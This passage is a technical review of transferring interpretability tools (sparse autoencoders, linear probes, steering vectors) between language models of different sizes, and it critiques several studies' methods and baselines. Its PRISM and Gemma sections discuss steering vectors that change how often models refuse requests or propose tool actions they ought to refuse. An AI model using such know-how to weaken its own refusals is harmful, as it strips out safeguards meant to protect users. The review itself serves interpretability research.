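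The saving depends on already having an SAE for the small model. Training one on Pythia-70m took about $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and a full run on Pythia-160m took $1.2 \times 10^{17}$. Saving half of the larger run saves only $0.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, so training the small SAE just for this purpose would use more compute overall. The estimates also leave out the compute needed to run the language models and collect activations. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more compute than it saved.

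The advantage of the transferred start probably shrinks with longer training. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the form $C^{-\beta}$ to the reconstruction error, where $C$ is the compute. For Pythia, $\beta$ was 0.14 with the transferred start and 0.16 with the random start. For GPT-2, it was 0.10 and 0.15, so in both cases the error fell faster from a random start. The fits are rough and don't allow for error that training can't remove.

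Features initialized from the transferred weights also changed direction less during training than randomly initialized ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the transfer placed features near their final directions, but it could also be because an SAE's features depend on its starting weights. Comparing the finished dictionary with several others trained from scratch on B would help separate the two explanations.

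#### Structural and semantic features

To find out which features transfer well, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences so that the grammar stayed the same but the meaning was unrelated. For example, a list of fruit might become a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version of a sentence, as a feature for the last comma in a list would. They called all other features, such as one for food, semantic.

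A feature's estimated effect on the prediction is its strength multiplied by how much its decoder direction raises the score of the actual next token. The transfer score is the correlation across tokens between this effect in model A and the transferred feature's effect in model B. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly.

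One reason may be that structural features fire often. A map fitted to minimise squared error will tend to preserve directions that many tokens use, because this reduces the error more than preserving directions that few tokens use. The definition of a structural feature also favours frequent ones, since a feature that fires on many tokens is more likely to fire on all versions of a sentence by chance. The effects of frequency and grammar are therefore hard to separate in this result. Either way, a good average score is weak evidence that a particular feature about a rare topic will transfer well.

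Three features with a known role in GPT-2 small kept that role in GPT-2 medium. Two were entropy features, which write mainly along directions that barely affect the token scores. The third turns an attention head off by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. After transfer, it still did this for one head but had the opposite effect on another. A feature can respond to the same inputs in both models and still act differently, because its effect depends on the layers that take it as input.

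### The rules for a probe and a steering vector

A probe reads from the stream and a steering vector adds to it, so they need different rules. To use A's linear probe $w \cdot h_A + c$ on B, we map B's activation down and apply the probe:

$$w \cdot (h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow) + c = (w P_\downarrow^\top) \cdot h_B + (w \cdot b_\downarrow + c)$$

Translating every activation from B gives the same score as translating the probe once and using $w P_\downarrow^\top$ as its direction in B. The new constant sets the threshold between yes and no. Without it, the probe would rank inputs correctly but might put most of them on the same side of the threshold.

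A steering vector goes up through the other map, without the constant:

$$\tilde{v} = \frac{v P_\uparrow}{\lVert v P_\uparrow \rVert}$$

A steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so the constant $b_\uparrow$ that the map adds to each average cancels. Dividing by the length is necessary because the two models' activations can differ greatly in magnitude. The steering strength then has to be set again in B.

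Suppose A holds $(x, y)$ and B holds $(10x, y)$. A probe that computes $x + y$ has the direction $(1, 1)$ in A and should have the direction $(0.1, 1)$ in B. A steering vector that adds one to both $x$ and $y$ is also $(1, 1)$ in A, but it should be $(10, 1)$ in B. Converting the probe as if it were a steering vector would give it the direction $(10, 1)$, so it would compute $100x + y$. The rules for probes and steering vectors agree only when the map from A to B is a rotation, possibly with one overall scale factor.

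### How well the probes carried over

Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m and tested them on eight text-classification datasets. One kind of probe used all of an activation's coordinates. When they trained this kind on the small model and applied it to translated activations from the large one, its average accuracy was similar to that of a probe trained on the large model.

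The other kind of probe used the 1 to 50 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Without retraining, these probes beat probes on random features in most datasets but did badly on those about code and language. Training new probes on the same transferred features raised accuracy almost to that of probes on features from an SAE trained on the large model.

The recovery after retraining means that the features still held the information, but the old probe's weights or threshold no longer fitted them. Code and foreign languages are probably rare in the web text used to fit the maps, so poor coverage is a likely cause, as it was for the correctness tools of Armstrong and colleagues.

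The probes in these tests classify the text the model is reading. The small model could classify that text directly, so this task doesn't require a transferred probe. Transfer is more valuable for detecting a property of the large model itself, such as whether its answer is wrong. Sadeghi and Becker's cross-family truthfulness results come closer to this use.

### Steering the language of a reply

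Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors for 20 languages in both directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured how often the model replied in the target language to 163 English prompts that didn't ask for it. Without steering, this happened at most 1% of the time. The table shows the percentage of replies in the target language for eight of the languages and the average for all 20.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
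|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 | 42 | 25 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Hungarian | 2 | 1 | 72 | 6 |
| Average of 20 | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

German and Spanish transferred almost perfectly in both directions, while Czech hardly transferred. Transfer worked better for languages more common in the web text, which again suggests that it depends on coverage.

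In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the vector from the 2B model worked far better than the 9B model's own. This is surprising, and the pattern of scores suggests a fault in the comparison. When the languages are sorted alphabetically by two-letter code, the 9B model's own vectors score 9% or less for all nine languages from French to Romanian, and between 17% and 87% for all the others. A problem in one part of the run would explain this, but nothing obvious about the nine languages does, and the 2B model's own vectors worked in all of them. Without those nine, the 9B model's own vectors average 54% and the transferred ones 18%, a much larger gap than the one between the averages in the table.

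The way Chen and colleagues set the strength also limits what the result means in practice. They replaced the component of each activation along $v$ with a fixed value $\bar{z}$:

$$h' = h + (\bar{z} - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average component on text in the target language, and it was measured again in the new model. Anyone who has run that text through the new model could also compute a steering vector for that model directly, so the experiment tests whether the direction carries over but doesn't show whether transfer saves data.

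Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. Transferred vectors never did better than the target model's own, and those transferred from small to large models were generally weak. Chen and colleagues suspect that chat markers caused the problem, because these vectors came from the last token of a chat prompt and the maps were trained on data without such markers. Some vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples, so they were noisy before the transfer.

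### The same two models, matched at different layers

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* also describes steering transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, using affine maps fitted on 10 million tokens. It aims for similar relative depths, but the listed settings pair layer 20 with layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Chen and colleagues paired layer 20 of the same small model with layer 33. Both groups report successful steering, although their target layers in the 9B model are almost a third of the network apart. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that successful steering shouldn't be treated as proof that two layers correspond.

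The first test used a vector that changes how often a model refuses requests. The researchers tried various layers and strengths until they found a layer that worked in each model, then fitted the map. The transferred vector had much the same effect as the target model's own vector, in both directions. They sampled 15 replies at each strength.

The second test used 13 sets of two-choice questions about a model's attitudes. For each strength, the researchers correlated the answers under the transferred vector with the answers under the 9B model's own vector. Each set's average correlation was between 0.73 and 0.98. But this correlation can be high even when steering does nothing, because the unsteered scores already vary from question to question. At zero strength, it is exactly 1. If the unsteered scores had a standard deviation of 2 and each vector added unrelated changes with a standard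 deviation of 0.5, the correlation would still be $4 / 4.25 = 0.94$. Correlating the *changes* from the unsteered scores would be a fairer test.

The formula for the transfer is also questionable, because it adds the map's constant to the steering vector. If the mapped vector is $(1, 0)$ and the constant is $(0, 3)$, the result is $(1, 3)$, and the opposite vector becomes $(-1, 3)$. These should point in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity is 0.8. The constant may have been too small to matter in these experiments, but there is no reason to include it.

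The paper's evidence from SAE dictionaries is weaker still. The researchers used least squares to predict the 16,384 decoder vectors of a 2B dictionary from those with the same index in a 9B dictionary, and the total error was about 114. If every decoder vector has length one, as is usual, predicting zero for all of them would give an error of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. A fit with 3,584 inputs to 16,384 unrelated rows explains about 22% of the squared length by chance, which lowers the error to 113, so two unrelated dictionaries would give about the same result. The paper reports much larger errors for random matrices, but perhaps only because their entries were larger. The dictionaries may still share many features in a different order, which this test wouldn't detect.

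The paper also summarises concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). They mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to translate activations, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. They trained the translation on the same data that produced the steering vectors. That data covers the behaviour in question well, but success with it is weaker evidence that the map would transfer a vector for a different behaviour.

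### A map that needs no text

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, avoid activations altogether. Like Dar and colleagues, they use a shared vocabulary as a bridge. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ hold the two models' unembedding vectors, which turn the final activation into token scores, with one row for each shared token. Lee and colleagues find the matrix $Q$ that minimises

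$$\lVert U_A Q - U_B \rVert_F^2$$

and use $vQ$ as the steering vector in B. They moved vectors for seven behaviours between Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a vector against toxic language between four sizes of GPT-2. In most cases the effects resembled those of the target's own vectors.

The method can work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so part of a vector added early remains at the end and raises the scores of particular tokens. A vector for short-term preferences, moved from the 8B to the 3B model, lay close to tokens such as "simpler" and "immediate". The method should work less well when a vector acts by changing what later layers compute.

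It also gives no evidence about which layers correspond, because the same $Q$ is used for every layer. And it depends on the two vocabularies being arranged similarly, which Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Llama 3 but not in Gemma 2. The transfers between Gemma models through activation maps show that not every method depends on this similarity.

### Larger gaps in size

Most of these transfers are between models a few billion parameters apart. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) goes up to 70 billion. It studies a direction in tool-using models that is linked to how often they propose tool actions they ought to refuse. The researchers fitted the maps only on harmless requests, using ridge regression between the 256 main directions of each layer. To transfer the direction, they multiplied it by the map, left out the constants and scaled the result to length one.

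They chose each layer separately, picking the one where a probe best predicted the behaviour. Layer numbers in the table count the blocks already applied, and the table compares their choice with relative depth. The last two columns show by how many percentage points the rate of such actions changed when they added the direction.

| Models | Layer in small model | Layer in large model | Relative depth predicts | Transferred direction | Large model's own direction |
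|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | 19 of 32 | 41 of 64 | 38 | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 22 of 34 | 21 of 40 | 26 | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 27 of 32 | 79 of 80 | 68 | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Subtracting the direction lowered the rate by 7.7 points in the 14B Ministral model and by 35.2 points in the 70B Llama model. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by less than three points in every case. Bonás and colleagues conclude that transferred directions are not consistently better than directions computed in the target model.

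The Qwen result is the best argument for transfer. The larger Qwen model almost never showed the behaviour, so there were few examples for computing its own direction, which probably explains why that direction had so little effect. A smaller model that shows the behaviour more often can supply the missing examples. But the same scarcity makes the choice of layers in Qwen unreliable. The check on the 9B model's layers had only two positive responses among 2,560, and both came from closely related requests.

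In the Llama comparison, the researchers selected a strength of 4 for the transferred direction and 8 for the model's own, so part of the difference comes from strength. The size of the effect also depends on the AI judge used. The 35-point reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points with other judges, and no human checked the labels.

None of this shows that the layers correspond. Bonás and colleagues note that the best layer for a probe isn't necessarily the best one for an intervention, and the layer selected in the 70B model comes just before its final one.

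### Between model families

Tedeschini's master's thesis, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, extends the approach of Chen and colleagues to pairs drawn from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Tedeschini joined whole models and didn't transfer probes or steering vectors. Performance losses were comparable to those within a family, but that is a low standard because some of the joined models in the Pythia and Gemma families did so badly.

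In plots of the joined models' activations, translated activations formed separate clusters from normal ones, even for the same token. Balogh and Jelasity found the same kind of mismatch in image networks. The mismatch is a particular concern for probes and SAEs, because they were fitted to normal activations.

### What a transferred vector has to beat

A transferred steering vector should at least do better than no steering, and a random vector of the same length is a common second baseline. The importance of the random baseline depends on the behaviour. A random vector is very unlikely to make a model reply in fluent German, but it can easily change which of two answers the model chooses.

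A random vector is often too weak a baseline. In the large models tested by Bonás and colleagues, random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points. But in the 70B Llama model, a direction built from real activations with shuffled behaviour labels raised the rate by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the transferred direction. This may be because a weighted sum of real activations follows the directions in which activations vary, which a random direction in thousands of dimensions mostly misses. The transferred direction's large effect in Llama may therefore come more from disturbing an important part of the stream than from carrying the right concept. A better test is to shuffle the labels in the small model several times, send each resulting vector through the same map, and check whether the real vector's effect stands out from theirs.

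The most demanding comparison is with a vector computed directly in the target model. If $e$ is the measured effect, the recovered share is

$$R = \frac{e_{\text{transferred}} - e_{\text{none}}}{e_{\text{own}} - e_{\text{none}}}$$

For steering the 9B Gemma model, $R$ is 98% for German and 39% for Swedish. For French it is about 850%, but only because the target's own vector barely worked. Researchers should therefore report all three effects as well as the ratio, and choose the strength for each vector by the same rule on separate prompts.

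The comparison should also include how much data each method needs. The Gemma maps used up to 23 million tokens of paired text, while a language vector needs about 100 pairs of sentences. For a single behaviour with plenty of examples, computing the vector directly in the target model takes far less data. A map is worth fitting when it will be used to transfer many tools, or when the examples exist only for the small model. A transferred probe should be compared with a new probe trained on as many labels from the target model as one could realistically collect.

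Most of these studies choose one pair of layers before measuring the transfer, so they can't show how much the choice matters. Refitting the map to neighbouring and distant target layers would test this. Computing the target's own vector at each of these layers is essential, because some layers are easier to steer than others whatever the vector. If $R$ is just as high at a distant layer, the result doesn't support the predicted match over the distant one. A good first test would compare layers 20 and 33 of Gemma 2 9B on the same vectors and prompts.
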